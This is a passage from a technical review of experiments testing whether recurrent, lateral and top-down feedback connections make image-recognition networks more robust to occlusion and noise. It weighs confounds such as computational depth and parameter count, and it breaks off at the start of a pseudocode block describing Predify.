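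Under the heaviest debris, BLT made less than a third as many errors as B-K. Its lead was much smaller in the clutter task, and BT did worse than B-K with four or five digits. As more digits were added, errors rose about as fast in most of the recurrent networks as in the feedforward ones. Recurrence may help less with clutter because a network can simply suppress debris, but it also has to identify the digits that block others.

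After training on the heaviest debris, B-K misclassified only 0.3% of digits without debris, a lower rate than any of the recurrent networks, so its errors on digits with debris did not come from failing to learn the digits. Parameter count doesn't explain the results either, because B-F had the most parameters of the six networks and still misclassified 68.5% of the heavily covered digits.

The size of each unit's receptive field, the part of the image that affects it, explains the results better. In a 32-pixel-wide image, a second-layer unit has a receptive field 8 pixels wide in B and B-F, and 14 pixels wide in B-K. In BL it grows to 20 pixels over the four steps, as lateral connections pass information between neighbouring units. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that B-K did well because its larger filters widen the receptive field, which provides some of the benefit of recurrence. The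 recurrent networks were also deeper. Leaving out the readout, BL has a computational depth of 5 and BT and BLT a depth of 8, while all three feedforward networks have a depth of 2. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether the recurrent connections themselves helped, or whether larger receptive fields and more depth would have been enough.

Recurrence also helped with random pixel noise. On handwritten digits with noise twice as strong as the signal, BLT had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 17.4% for B-K. The team had expected no benefit, because the best filter for detecting a fixed feature stays the best when independent noise covers the image, though strictly this holds only for linear filters.

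### A deeper control

In *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) ran a similar comparison with a stronger feedforward baseline. Their B-D network has four layers instead of two and the same number of parameters as BL (28,394 in the version for single grey images). They also enlarged the filters of B-K to 6 × 6, which gave it slightly more parameters than BLT.

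Their pictures were also more varied. Each showed a target behind two other objects. The objects could be handwritten digits, clothes or computer-rendered household items of the kind a robot might handle. The target stood 50 cm from a virtual viewer, each occluder stood 10 cm closer than the object behind it, and between 20% and 80% of the target was hidden. The digits and clothes came in two versions, one with the target always in the centre and one with it anywhere in the picture. The networks received all the images at 32 by 32 pixels.

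| Error rate (%) | B-K | B-D | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, centred | 30.5 | 16.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Digits, anywhere | 42.9 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Clothes, centred | 29.2 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Clothes, anywhere | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Household objects, centred | 28.4 | 19.9 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

B-D beat every recurrent network when the target was in the centre, but lost to BL and BLT when the target could be anywhere. Ernst and colleagues suspect that B-D relied on a bias in the centred pictures. All the objects stand on the same virtual floor, so the upper middle of the target tends to stay visible, and a network can do well by learning what that part looks like. On this view, the recurrent networks learned a more general way to deal with occlusion. This is plausible, but B-D also shrinks its feature maps more often than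 the recurrent networks do and, with a depth of 4, is still shallower than they are. Either difference could have worsened its performance when the target could be anywhere.

The household objects are a weaker test than they seem, because a linear classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 25.0% of them, slightly fewer than BT. Many of these objects must differ enough in colour or brightness at fixed positions that recognising them takes little visual processing. The same classifier performed close to chance on the digits and clothes that could appear anywhere.

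The networks also received pairs of images, as if from two eyes. The second image shows a little more of the target. The target also lines up in the two images while the occluders don't, which is a clue to what to ignore. Every network made fewer errors with two images than with one. For digits that could appear anywhere, BL made 25% fewer errors than B-D with one image and 29% fewer with two, so the recurrent network seems to have used the extra information slightly better.

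### What each kind of connection adds

Lateral connections account for most of the gain in both studies. On the digits that could appear anywhere, adding lateral connections to B cut the error rate from 51.3% to 25.2%. Adding only top-down feedback to B cut it to 31.5%, and adding feedback to BL cut it only slightly further, to 24.5%. With two images, BLT was no better than BL. Spoerer and colleagues found no difference between BL and BLT under light or moderate debris, and a modest difference under heavy debris (11.1% for BL and 9.3% for BLT).

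Comparing BL with BT is a little unfair to feedback, because BL has two sets of added connections and BT only one. Comparing BL with BLT is more informative, because adding feedback to BL increases both parameters and depth but still helps little. In such a shallow network, though, the feedback comes from a layer that is barely more abstract than the one it goes to, so it can't carry the kind of signal that theories of top-down inference describe, such as a guess about what the object is.

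Kang and colleagues tried feedback in somewhat deeper networks, with three convolutional layers and another hidden layer above them. They tested many patterns of top-down connection and found that a large number were hard to train and performed poorly. They report only the four patterns that could compete with ordinary recurrent networks, so those results are a favourable selection. In later tests, the best of the four sent feedback from the third layer straight to the first. A bad result for one top-down network may therefore reflect a poor choice of connections or a failure of training rather than a flaw in feedback itself.

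### Revising a first guess

Researchers can read a recurrent network's answer at every time step and see how it changes. Ernst and colleagues found that BLT reinforced a correct first guess on about 80% of the test images and revised its first guess on about 20%. In one example, it first read a partly covered 2 as a 5. Training penalised wrong answers at every step, including the first, so it did not favour starting with a bad guess and improving it slowly.

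The network's internal activity for an occluded digit also moved closer to the typical activity for an uncovered digit of the same class, relative to the typical activity for the occluders' classes. The researchers then mapped how much each pixel contributed to the answer. If all 1,024 pixels contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.098%. The average target pixel's share rose from 0.112% at the first step to 0.209% at the fourth, while the average occluder pixel's share fell to 0.093%.

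This is good evidence that the network learns to discount whatever is in front of the target, but weaker evidence that it needs recurrence to do so, since a deep feedforward network might show the same progression across its layers.

Perceptual hysteresis, where what an observer sees in an ambiguous picture depends on what came just before, is more specific to recurrence. Someone watching a 9 gradually turn into a 4 tends to still see a 9 in some frames where someone watching the sequence in reverse sees a 4. To test this in networks, the team generated 40-frame sequences for all 45 pairs of digits and showed the networks one frame per time step. The networks had trained only on still, uncovered digits.

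All 45 sequences produced hysteresis, but the network switched between the two digits without outputting a third in only about half of them. In those cases, the switch came at a different frame in each direction, with an average gap of 9.4 frames for BL, 8.9 for BT and 5.9 for BLT. A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time can't behave like this, because its output depends only on the current frame.

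Hysteresis could help or hurt robustness. When a cat walks behind a fence, a memory of the previous frames might help the network keep classifying it as a cat. But a network that started with the wrong answer might also keep that answer for too long. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because the digits in the middle of the sequence were ambiguous and had no right answer.

### Depth against parameters

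Kang and colleagues ran the most thorough of the three studies, comparing 23 architectures. Each picture showed two items of clothing on a black background, with one hiding 50% to 75% of the other. The items came from four classes (T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots), and the researchers rotated and shifted them at random. The main task was to name both items.

Their recurrent networks use LSTM layers, which have learned gates that control how much of the previous state to keep. The basic network, Rec, runs for two steps and identifies the front object at the first and the rear object at the second. Rec 5 and Rec 10 run for longer and identify the front object at the second-last step and the rear object at the last. Rec Control is the same network as Rec but stops after one step, where it must identify both objects. For every architecture, the team tried 90 random combinations of training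 settings and then trained five copies with the best combination, so poorly chosen settings are a less likely explanation for the results than in most such comparisons.

| Network | Structure | Accuracy at naming both items |
|---|---|---|
| Rec Control | 4 hidden layers, 1 step | below all the other recurrent and feedforward networks |
| FF | 4 hidden layers | below every recurrent network that names the front item first |
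| FF Wide | as FF, with twice the units | somewhat above FF, below most recurrent networks |
| Rec | 4 hidden layers, 2 steps | above FF |
| Rec 5 | as Rec, 5 steps | clearly above Rec |
| FF Wider Taller | 12 convolutional layers, four times FF's units per layer | nearly equal to Rec 10, clearly above most recurrent networks |
| Rec 10 | as Rec, 10 steps | best of the recurrent networks |

Rec Control, Rec, Rec 5 and Rec 10 have the same layers and the same number of parameters, so the differences between them must come from the extra steps. Rec Control is at some disadvantage to FF because its top hidden layer is half the size, on the assumption that a recurrent network names one item at a time. Across all the networks, the number of parameters was only weakly related to accuracy. Computational depth predicted accuracy much better, whether the depth came from more layers or more steps,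 although accuracy improved little beyond a depth of about eight.

These results explain why the earlier experiments favoured recurrence so strongly. The feedforward controls of Spoerer and colleagues had two layers, and the deepest feedforward control of Ernst and colleagues had four. When Kang and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, the recurrent networks also outperformed the feedforward ones by a wide margin. A feedforward network matched them only when it had many more layers and units.

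A version of FF Wider Taller that repeated the same operation by sharing weights across some layers did slightly worse than the version with separate weights. Further controls suggested that the deep feedforward network had not learned a recurrent solution on its own. On this task, repetition therefore seems to provide depth with fewer parameters, but no robustness to occlusion beyond what the depth itself gives.

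The differences between architectures shrank when the networks received the two items as separate, complete pictures, so ease of training alone does not explain the ranking.

### Naming the front object first

Kang and colleagues' second result, which concerns explaining away, seems at first to contradict their first. If a network uses the occluder to account for missing features, having to name the front object first should help it name the rear one.

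They therefore trained each architecture again to name only the rear item. The recurrent networks named it at the last step in both tasks, so they had the same amount of time to recognise it. Almost all of them recognised it better when they also had to name the front item a step earlier. The feedforward networks did slightly worse when they had to name both items, which they do at the same time.

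Naming the rear object first didn't improve recognition of the front one, which suggests that an extra label doesn't help simply by giving the network more to learn from. This control is only moderately convincing, because the front object is fully visible and its recognition has less room to improve.

A further test compared Rec, which identifies the front item first, with a version that identifies the rear item first. Both networks learned both labels and identified the rear item at the same depth, but Rec recognised it more accurately. The reversed network might have been less accurate because it had to retain information about the front item while identifying the rear one. That can't explain the first test, where the network trained only on the rear item had nothing else to retain and still did worse. Together, the two tests make a fairly strong case that identifying the front item first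 helps a network recognise the rear one.

The team also showed Rec a picture and, after the first step, replaced its internal state with the state produced by a different picture. The second picture had the same rear item but a front item of another class, another orientation or both. The replacement made recognition of the rear item significantly worse, especially in the lower layers, but hardly changed recognition of the front item.

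This shows that the network relies on what it computed at the first step. It is less clear whether it relies specifically on information about the occluder. A bag turned sideways covers different parts of the pullover behind it, so the replacement state would also contain evidence about the wrong parts of the pullover. The amount hidden was similar in the original and altered pictures, but the visible parts may have differed.

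Explaining away did not require a loop. Three modified feedforward networks named the front item at an intermediate layer and the rear item at a later one. In the smallest, the first answer branches off after the second convolutional layer and the second comes after the third. All three recognised the rear item better than versions that named it first, even though the rear item's label came at the same depth in both.

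The two results are compatible because a network can give its answers in order without recurrence. Depth determines how much processing the network can do before it answers, and naming the front item first encourages it to use some of that processing to account for the occluder. A feedforward network has to be designed to answer in sequence, whereas a recurrent network does so naturally. The gain from explaining away was also modest, so an ordinary deep feedforward network could outperform most of the recurrent ones without it.

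Kang and colleagues found the same effect in more realistic images. They rendered about 164,000 images of 3D objects from ten classes in cluttered rooms, with 30% to 50% of the rear object covered, and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained CORnet-R on them. The network recognised the rear object better when it classified the front one first. This gap narrowed as the network ran for more steps but remained significant at every number of steps tested.

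This experiment compares two orders of answering, so it provides little evidence about whether CORnet-R would beat a feedforward network on the same scenes. The team also split the images into training and test sets at random, so the same 3D models could appear in both. The experiment therefore tests generalization to new views and arrangements more than to new objects.

### Do people explain away occluders?

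Kang and colleagues varied whether people saw the front object in advance, because people can't be told to ignore it in the way that a network can be trained without its label. Online participants saw a single object for half a second, then a picture of two objects for 400 milliseconds, with one covering 70% to 90% of the other. They then chose which of two objects had been at the back. In half of the comparison, the first picture showed the upcoming front object, and in the other half it showed an unrelated object.

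Of the 182 people who started, 41 passed the checks on attention, speed and accuracy. They chose correctly 76.5% of the time after seeing the occluder and 72.5% of the time after seeing an unrelated object. Guessing would give 50%. They also answered faster after seeing the occluder, in 0.935 seconds compared with 0.974. Their accuracy was higher after seeing the occluder at low, medium and high levels of occlusion.

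Ordinary priming doesn't easily explain this, because it makes people quicker to recognise an object they have already seen, and here they had to recognise the other object. But every trial had a first picture, so part of the four-point difference could come from unrelated objects distracting people by giving them three objects to keep in mind instead of two. The experiment also can't show whether the brain uses a loop to exploit the head start, because the feedforward networks that named the front item first got a similar benefit without a loop.

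### Rebuilding the hidden object

A stronger form of explaining away would recover the appearance of the whole object, including its hidden parts. Kang and colleagues built a model called Recon-Net to test whether this is feasible. They based it on monkey recordings in which many V4 neurons responded twice to a partly hidden shape, and activity in the prefrontal cortex often peaked between the two responses. One interpretation is that the prefrontal cortex repairs the representation and sends it back.

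Recon-Net receives the occluded picture and a separate picture of the front item. Its generator, trained on complete items of clothing, turns a code of 62 numbers into an image. At each of five steps, a second network compares the image generated from the current code with the two input pictures and corrects the code. This is close to predictive coding, except that a trained network calculates the correction, whereas a Rao–Ballard model follows a gradient.

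The researchers tested Recon-Net's reconstructions with a classifier that had never seen an occluded picture. Such classifiers lost about 20% in accuracy when given occluded pictures directly. With the reconstructions, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on occluded pictures. Most of the improvement came in the first few steps, though Recon-Net sometimes started with the wrong kind of item and corrected it later.

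Recon-Net was given help that a real visual system wouldn't have. In the main tests the rear item was always upright and centred. Performance dropped substantially when the item could be rotated or shifted, unless separately trained networks first estimated and reversed the change. Recon-Net was also given a separate picture of the occluder, but results were similar without it. The model shows that a top-down loop can restore hidden features in a simple setting, but not that this is a better way to recognise objects. A classifier trained directly on occluded pictures did slightly better and handled rotated items without difficulty.

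### From training pictures to photographs

Nearly all of these networks were tested on the same kind of occlusion they were trained on. This is a reasonable way to compare architectures, but robustness usually means performing well under unfamiliar conditions. A network that has learned to ignore fragments of digits may do badly with branches or shadows, and these experiments don't show whether recurrence would help it adapt.

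Kang and colleagues found that networks trained only on heavily covered items did even better on uncovered ones, while networks trained on uncovered items did poorly on covered ones. Learning to handle occlusion barely changed the networks' internal responses to uncovered items. The changes appeared mainly in the higher layers and for covered items. Comparing networks with brain activity on clear pictures of single objects could therefore miss the differences that matter for occlusion.

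Maniquet and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar occluders, since the networks they compared had been trained on uncovered objects. Recurrence again gave no significant advantage once they accounted for network size.

Photographs of real scenes are harder to control, and the best evidence from them concerns standard networks. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) cut 88,000 images of objects in 23 classes from ordinary videos and sorted them by whether the object was fully visible, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. Even a perfect observer would lose some accuracy as more of an object is hidden, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network is fragile. To estimate what accuracy is possible, the researchers had 20 people classify a subset of the images.

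Newer convolutional networks did better on the occluded photographs than older ones such as VGG. Vision transformers did better still, and were only modestly less accurate than people. The newest designs Kassaw and colleagues list are from 2021, so current models may well have closed more of the gap. These are feedforward networks that improved through better architectures, more data and better training, which makes it much harder to argue that recognising occluded objects requires recurrence.

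The exception was diffuse occlusion, where an object shows through many small gaps in something like a fence or foliage. It reduced the networks' accuracy far more than people's, and convolutional networks' accuracy fell the most. Maniquet and colleagues' recurrent networks showed no particular advantage when objects were behind perforated screens, even though lateral connections ought to help join fragments across gaps.

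## Controlled experiments on noisy images

Occlusion hides some parts of an object completely. With pixel noise, every part remains faintly visible, so a network has to combine a lot of weak evidence. In experiments by Spoerer and colleagues, the network with only top-down feedback (BT) had an error rate of 8.7% on the noisiest handwritten digits, compared with 11.5% for the network with only lateral connections (BL), although BL had nearly 50% more parameters. The network with both (BLT) did no better than BT on the noisy digits. On digits partly hidden by debris, however, BL did better than BT.

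But the team trained only one copy of each network, so part of the gap between BT and BL could be chance.

### Isolating top-down feedback

Greco and colleagues trained 40 networks to measure what top-down feedback adds to lateral connections. Each has three convolutional layers with lateral connections and runs for ten time steps on CIFAR-10 images. Half also send the third layer's output back to the first layer, where an extra convolution merges it with the bottom-up signal. This pathway accounts for about 28% of the feedback networks' 1.59 million parameters. To compensate, the lateral-only networks have more filters in every layer, bringing their total to 1.57 million.

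Greco's team also trained half the networks of each kind with dropout, a common technique that silences randomly chosen units during training. Each unit had a 50% chance of being silenced at every layer and time step, and the recurrent connections carried the effects to the next step. The team used dropout as a rough stand-in for the variability of real neurons. They trained ten networks of each of the four types on clean images. The networks classified about 70% of clean test images correctly, with the lateral-only networks slightly ahead.

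The two kinds of network have nearly the same number of parameters but differ in computational depth. Over ten steps, a lateral-only network has a depth of 12 and a feedback network has a depth of about 31, because each trip from the third layer back to the first adds three transformations. But if depth alone made networks robust, feedback should have helped with or without dropout.

For the noise test, the team corrupted 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the pixels with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 70% at the lowest noise level, depending on the network and time step, and from roughly 20% to 40% at the highest. The kind of network that did better as the noise increased depended on dropout.

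| Test images | Trained without dropout | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | lateral-only slightly better | lateral-only slightly better |
| Increasing Gaussian noise | lateral-only better | feedback better |
| Increasingly strong adversarial perturbations | feedback better at high strengths | feedback better |

Under heavy noise, the better network in each comparison reached higher peak accuracy and kept its accuracy up for more time steps. The networks with both feedback and dropout were the most robust of the four types.

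The noise changed at every time step, so each network received ten noisy versions of the same picture. Averaging them would reduce the noise to about a third of its original strength. A network that combines information well over time can benefit from this, but could not do so with a single grainy photograph. The result may therefore apply more to recognising a still object in a noisy video than to the fixed noise in ImageNet-C.

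Greco and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from top-down feedback because none of them used dropout. However, feedback helped on the noisy digits without dropout, possibly because Spoerer and colleagues penalised large weights during training, which also discourages overfitting. It is hard to say how general the interaction between dropout and feedback is, since Greco's team tried only one dropout rate on one set of images. That rate may also not suit both kinds of network equally well.

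### Fewer dimensions

The proposed explanation is that dropout stops the network from relying on a few particular units but makes its activity more erratic, and that feedback then holds the first layer's activity close to a low-dimensional manifold, a set of states that vary in relatively few independent ways. A curled sheet of paper is a simple example, since two numbers are enough to locate any point on it even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

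To estimate the number of dimensions, the researchers took the activity pattern for each image and found the two most similar patterns for other images. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second nearest pattern divided by the distance to the nearest. If the patterns locally fill $d$ dimensions evenly, then

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in a thousand. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of $d$.

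Lateral-only networks trained with dropout had first-layer activity with markedly more dimensions than any other type of network, while feedback networks trained with dropout had far fewer. The researchers also compared the first layer's activity at the last time step before and after it merged with the top-down signal. Merging reduced the number of dimensions for all three image types (clean, noisy and adversarial) only in networks with both feedback and dropout.

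The explanation works less well for Gaussian noise, where dropout reversed the ranking. On noisy images, merging also reduced the number of dimensions in feedback networks trained without dropout. After merging, those networks generally had fewer dimensions than the ones trained with dropout but were less robust, so having fewer dimensions is evidently not enough to make a network robust. The evidence is also only correlational, because the team never changed the number of dimensions directly.

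A second analysis supports a more modest explanation, that dropout spreads information about an image's category over many units, so noise in some of them does less damage. The researchers measured how much information about the category random groups of up to 200 first-layer units carried. In feedback networks trained with dropout, the top-down and merged signals carried more of this information under noise and attack than in those trained without it, but less on clean images. The information also grew faster as the group got larger.

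### Adversarial images and early answers

The adversarial test is weak evidence because it used only the one-step FGSM attack, and the team computed the perturbations on a separate two-layer network rather than on the networks under test. The largest perturbations changed each pixel value by 5% of its range, or about 13/255. Each network received the same altered image at every time step, so averaging over time could not explain the advantage of feedback in this test.

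Even without dropout, feedback helped against the stronger perturbations, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that feedback alone gives no robustness. But the lateral-only networks may have done worse partly because they were more like the small feedforward network that the perturbations were made for, and adversarial images tend to transfer best between similar networks.

Greco and colleagues also measured how well the networks traded accuracy for speed on clean images. A network stopped once the entropy of its output fell below a threshold. Entropy is zero when the network puts all the probability on one category and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For each network, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced accuracy and speed, weighted equally.

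By this measure, feedback networks did better with or without dropout. Those with dropout were about twice as fast as lateral-only networks without it, but their accuracy was about 10% lower. At the chosen thresholds, the networks typically answered after one or two steps, and feedback first arrives at step 2. Much of the time saved therefore probably came from accepting the first answer before feedback could change it. A higher threshold accepts less certain answers, although the researchers describe the higher thresholds of these networks as "cautious".

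### An advantage at equal depth

*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared recurrent networks with a feedforward one on a much wider range of corruptions. It used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to small images in 10 and 100 classes. The feedforward network was a ResNet with 24 convolutional blocks and 7.8 million parameters. The recurrent networks had 0.9 to 1.6 million parameters, and each repeatedly updated a single layer through lateral connections, with no top-down feedback.

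Two of the recurrent networks, Conv-GRU and Conv-LiGRU, have gates. In Conv-LiGRU, the team's own design, the update is

$$h_t = z_t \odot \tilde h_t + (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state, $\odot$ multiplies matching elements, and the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value. The network computes both the gate and the proposal from its previous state and an initial representation of the image, which stays available at every step. The third recurrent network, Recall, has no gates but also receives the image again at every step.

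The researchers trained the recurrent networks for 30 steps and tested them for up to 100. They took each network's answer from a step chosen by a method described below. They also trained versions of the gated networks with a penalty for every extra step, which made some of them stop very early. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

| Network | Steps (or blocks) used, on average | Accuracy |
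|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24 | 39.6% |
| Recall | 21 | 42.8% |
| Conv-GRU | 20 | 51.5% |
| Conv-LiGRU | 24 | 52.5% |
| Conv-GRU, stopping early | 3 | 49.9% |
| Conv-LiGRU, stopping early | 2 | 50.4% |

A recurrent network running for 24 steps also outperformed the ResNet at equal computational depth. On CIFAR-100-C, Conv-LiGRU averaged 24.3% and the ResNet 17.6%. Heavier noise required more steps. A recurrent network needed 6 steps to reach 60% accuracy at severity 3 and 13 steps at severity 5.

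The gains varied widely by type of corruption. Conv-LiGRU beat the ResNet by five to seven percentage points on the three kinds of pixel noise in CIFAR-10-C, but by more than 20 on brightness changes and JPEG compression. It did slightly worse than the ResNet on low-contrast images.

### Overthinking

A recurrent network can run for any number of steps, but more steps do not always help. Overthinking is when further processing turns a correct answer into a wrong one or merely wastes computation. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) defined it for feedforward networks whose middle layers already contain the right answer. When a recurrent network overthinks, its accuracy rises for a while and then falls. This also happens outside vision. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), running one model for two more steps than it used in training lowered its accuracy from 60.5%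 to 58.0%.

One explanation is that the network gradually loses the original input. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) found that accuracy on logical problems could collapse when recurrent networks ran for too long. Supplying the input again at every step, as Recall does, often prevented this. A training loss that encouraged steady progress also helped, the idea being that the network would then settle into a fixed state and its answer would stop changing.

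Tran and colleagues found that Conv-GRU's error on corrupted images kept growing even though the change from one step to the next shrank towards zero after about 20 steps. Small changes can still add up. If step $n$ moved the state by $1/n$, the steps would shrink steadily, but steps 21 to 100 could together move it by up to 1.6, further than the first step, which moved it by 1. Such a drift could carry the state across the boundary between two categories.

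Conv-LiGRU largely avoided overthinking. The researchers attribute this to removing Conv-GRU's reset gate, which can discard part of the previous state when computing a candidate for the new one. But they also changed the nonlinearity and added batch normalisation, so the improvement could come from any of the three changes.

The researchers chose when to stop the networks by giving them a second task with a known answer. They rotated each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network identify the rotation as well as the object. For each corruption, they used the step at which the network identified rotations best. Conv-LiGRU's average accuracy came within 0.4 percentage points of what the best possible choice of step would have given. The method can fail on individual images. In one noisy picture of a cat, the network became more confident of the right category while getting the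 rotation wrong.

### Why depth doesn't account for the result

Computational depth largely explained the advantage of recurrence in Kang and colleagues' occlusion experiments, but it can't explain the advantage here. Conv-LiGRU beat the 24-block ResNet by nearly 11 percentage points after only two steps, and running it for longer added about two more points, so most of the advantage comes from something other than repeated processing.

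Gating is one possible explanation. Recall, which has no gates, was only three points better than the ResNet on average and was worse on all three kinds of pixel noise. But Recall also differs from the gated networks in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The recurrent networks in the occlusion study had gates too, but a deep feedforward network matched the best of them, so gating can't be a general advantage. A feedforward network with the same gates but separate weights in each layer would be a better control.

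The task may matter more. Kang's team trained and tested its networks on the same kind of occlusion, while Tran and colleagues trained theirs on mild Gaussian noise and tested them on fog, blur and other unfamiliar corruptions. Reusing the same weights might favour features that remain useful in fog, but the small gain from Recall is evidence against a large effect.

Training may explain much of the rest. The ResNet classified only 50% of images correctly after a change in brightness, which usually leaves objects easy to recognise, so it may have been a poor classifier under these training conditions. Tran's team did not report the variation between training runs or the accuracy on clean images, which would have helped to separate robustness from general accuracy. The occlusion study tuned the training settings for every architecture, so its feedforward networks were stronger baselines.

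### Returning the output to the input

In the networks described so far, feedback travels between internal layers. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, instead sent the output of an entire network back to its input. The network's state has one part that a classifier reads and another, $v$, that joins the image as extra input on the next pass. In simplified form, the update is

$$h(t+1) = h(t) + e^{-t}F\big(x, v(t)\big)$$

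where $F$ is an ordinary deep network, such as a ResNet, and $x$ is the image. The factor $e^{-t}$ makes each correction count for less than the last. Over five passes the weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, so the first pass has nearly two-thirds of the total weight. This forces the state to settle as long as the corrections themselves don't grow.

The researchers trained networks with and without this loop on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, adding Gaussian noise during training.

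| Noise | Feedforward accuracy | Feedback accuracy | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 41.8% | 5.5 |
| Highest level tested | 26.0% | 27.8% | 1.8 |

The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost more accuracy as the noise increased, so it was not more robust in the sense of resisting degradation. Calhas and Oliveira attribute the narrowing gap to both networks approaching chance accuracy, but chance is 0.1% with 1,000 categories, and both networks were still above 25%. The feedback network also made five passes while the other made one, so the extra computation might explain why it was more accurate overall.

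A separate experiment on medical images controlled for the extra computation. The control network made the same number of passes with the same parameters, but its feedback signal was set to zero after the first pass. All the networks were trained on clean photographs of retinas, then classified versions with eight types of corruption. They were scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the cases.

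The network with feedback scored higher than the control on seven of the eight corruptions, and its average gain across all eight was about 0.009. The gains were largest, at about 0.02, for reduced brightness and contrast. On Gaussian noise, the network with feedback did no better than the control, scoring 0.691 against 0.692, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.701. Scores on uncorrupted retina images typically varied by 0.01 or more between copies of the same network, so the average gain is small by comparison.

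*Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025), by the same researchers, had reported a far larger effect in a simpler setting, where the task was to mark the pixels of a single polygon in a noisy image. Averaged over all noise levels, the feedback network scored 0.84 out of 1 and the feedforward network 0.32. Both had trained on only 200 images with the same levels of noise. At one fairly high level, the feedforward network labelled every pixel as part of the polygon, which looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what a single pass can do.

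### Feedback that improves the first pass

Loops can also affect what a network learns, and the benefit may remain after the loops are switched off. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added lateral connections and three top-down loops to the feedforward network VGG16 and trained the combined network on ImageNet. They tested it with the loops running for four iterations and with the first pass alone, which uses the same layers and number of parameters as plain VGG16.

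| Gaussian noise level | Plain VGG16 | First pass only | Four iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 56.7% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |

At the highest noise level, the first pass alone gave 96% of the improvement. The pattern was the same for partly hidden vehicles, where accuracy rose from 34.5% for plain VGG16 to 50.0% with the first pass and 50.7% with four iterations. A network trained with one iteration gained nearly as much under heavy noise.

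Training with loops seems to have made the bottom-up layers respond more consistently. The researchers grouped the activity patterns in a middle layer into clusters, many of which corresponded to recognisable parts of objects, such as eyes. After this training, noisy image patches more often stayed in the same cluster as their clean versions, but the clusters had not become more useful for classification.

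Extra training might have helped plain VGG16 too, and Yan and colleagues do not describe a version without loops that received the same training. They did train networks with only one kind of loop. The results at 50% noise show that the benefit did not always appear in the first pass.

| Loops used in training | First pass only | Four iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral only | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Top-down only | 11.3% | 16.1% |
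| Both | 18.0% | 18.2% |

With top-down feedback alone, the network's first pass was worse than plain VGG16, and the network became more robust only when the loops ran. Feedback can therefore help during recognition, but running the loops made little difference when the network also had lateral connections.

This makes it harder to interpret experiments that compare a network trained with loops to one trained without them, because a difference in robustness may come from the learned bottom-up weights. In Greco and colleagues' networks, the differences under noise and attack were largest at the final time step, so the first pass can't account for all of the benefit there.

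## Adding predictive feedback to networks already trained

Researchers can freeze the weights of a trained network and add feedback to it. This separates the effect of feedback during recognition from its effect on the bottom-up weights during training. The first pass (step 0) gives exactly the original network's answer, and any change at later steps comes from the feedback. Each network serves as its own control, with the same forward weights and training images.

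Adding feedback to an already trained network also avoids the problem of a poorly trained baseline. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier predictive coding network whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 had seemed to rise from about 60% to more than 70% with feedback. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule brought the feedforward baseline to 70% as well. With some extra normalisation layers, the baseline averaged 72%, the same as the recurrent network.

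Comparing a network at step 15 with the same network at step 0 is still an incomplete control, because by step 15 it has done far more computation and used extra weights in its feedback layers. Retrofitting experiments can show that extra processing helps a fixed classifier, but not that the processing had to be predictive feedback.

### One round of Predify

Predify is a software package that adds predictive coding to a trained convolutional network. Choksi and colleagues applied it to VGG16 and to EfficientNetB0, a newer and more accurate feedforward network. They divided VGG16 into five blocks of layers and EfficientNetB0 into eight. They gave each block a decoder, a small network that predicts the activity of the block below or, for the lowest block, the image.

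The decoders learned from clean ImageNet images, without labels, by minimising the squared error of their predictions after a single forward pass. They were not trained to remove noise, and the feedback loop did not run during training, which took seven or eight hours on one GPU.

During recognition, all the weights stay fixed and each block updates its state $h_n$ as follows:

$$h_n(t+1) = \beta_n F_n\big(h_{n-1}(t+1)\big) + \lambda_n d_n(t) + (1-\beta_n-\lambda_n)\,h_n(t) - \alpha_n \nabla\epsilon_{n-1}(t)$$

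The feedforward term applies the original block, $F_n$, to the new state of the block below. The feedback term pulls the state towards $d_n$, the prediction from the block above. The memory term keeps part of the old state. The error-correction term uses the gradient of $\epsilon_{n-1}$, the mean squared error of the block's own prediction of the block below, to change $h_n$ so that the prediction improves.

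In their first experiments, Choksi and colleagues used weights of 0.8 for the feedforward term, 0.1 for feedback and 0.01 for error correction, which left 0.1 for memory. The package's own defaults are different (0.3, 0.3 and 0.01). One round with the experimental weights looks like this:

```
for each block n, from lowest to highest:
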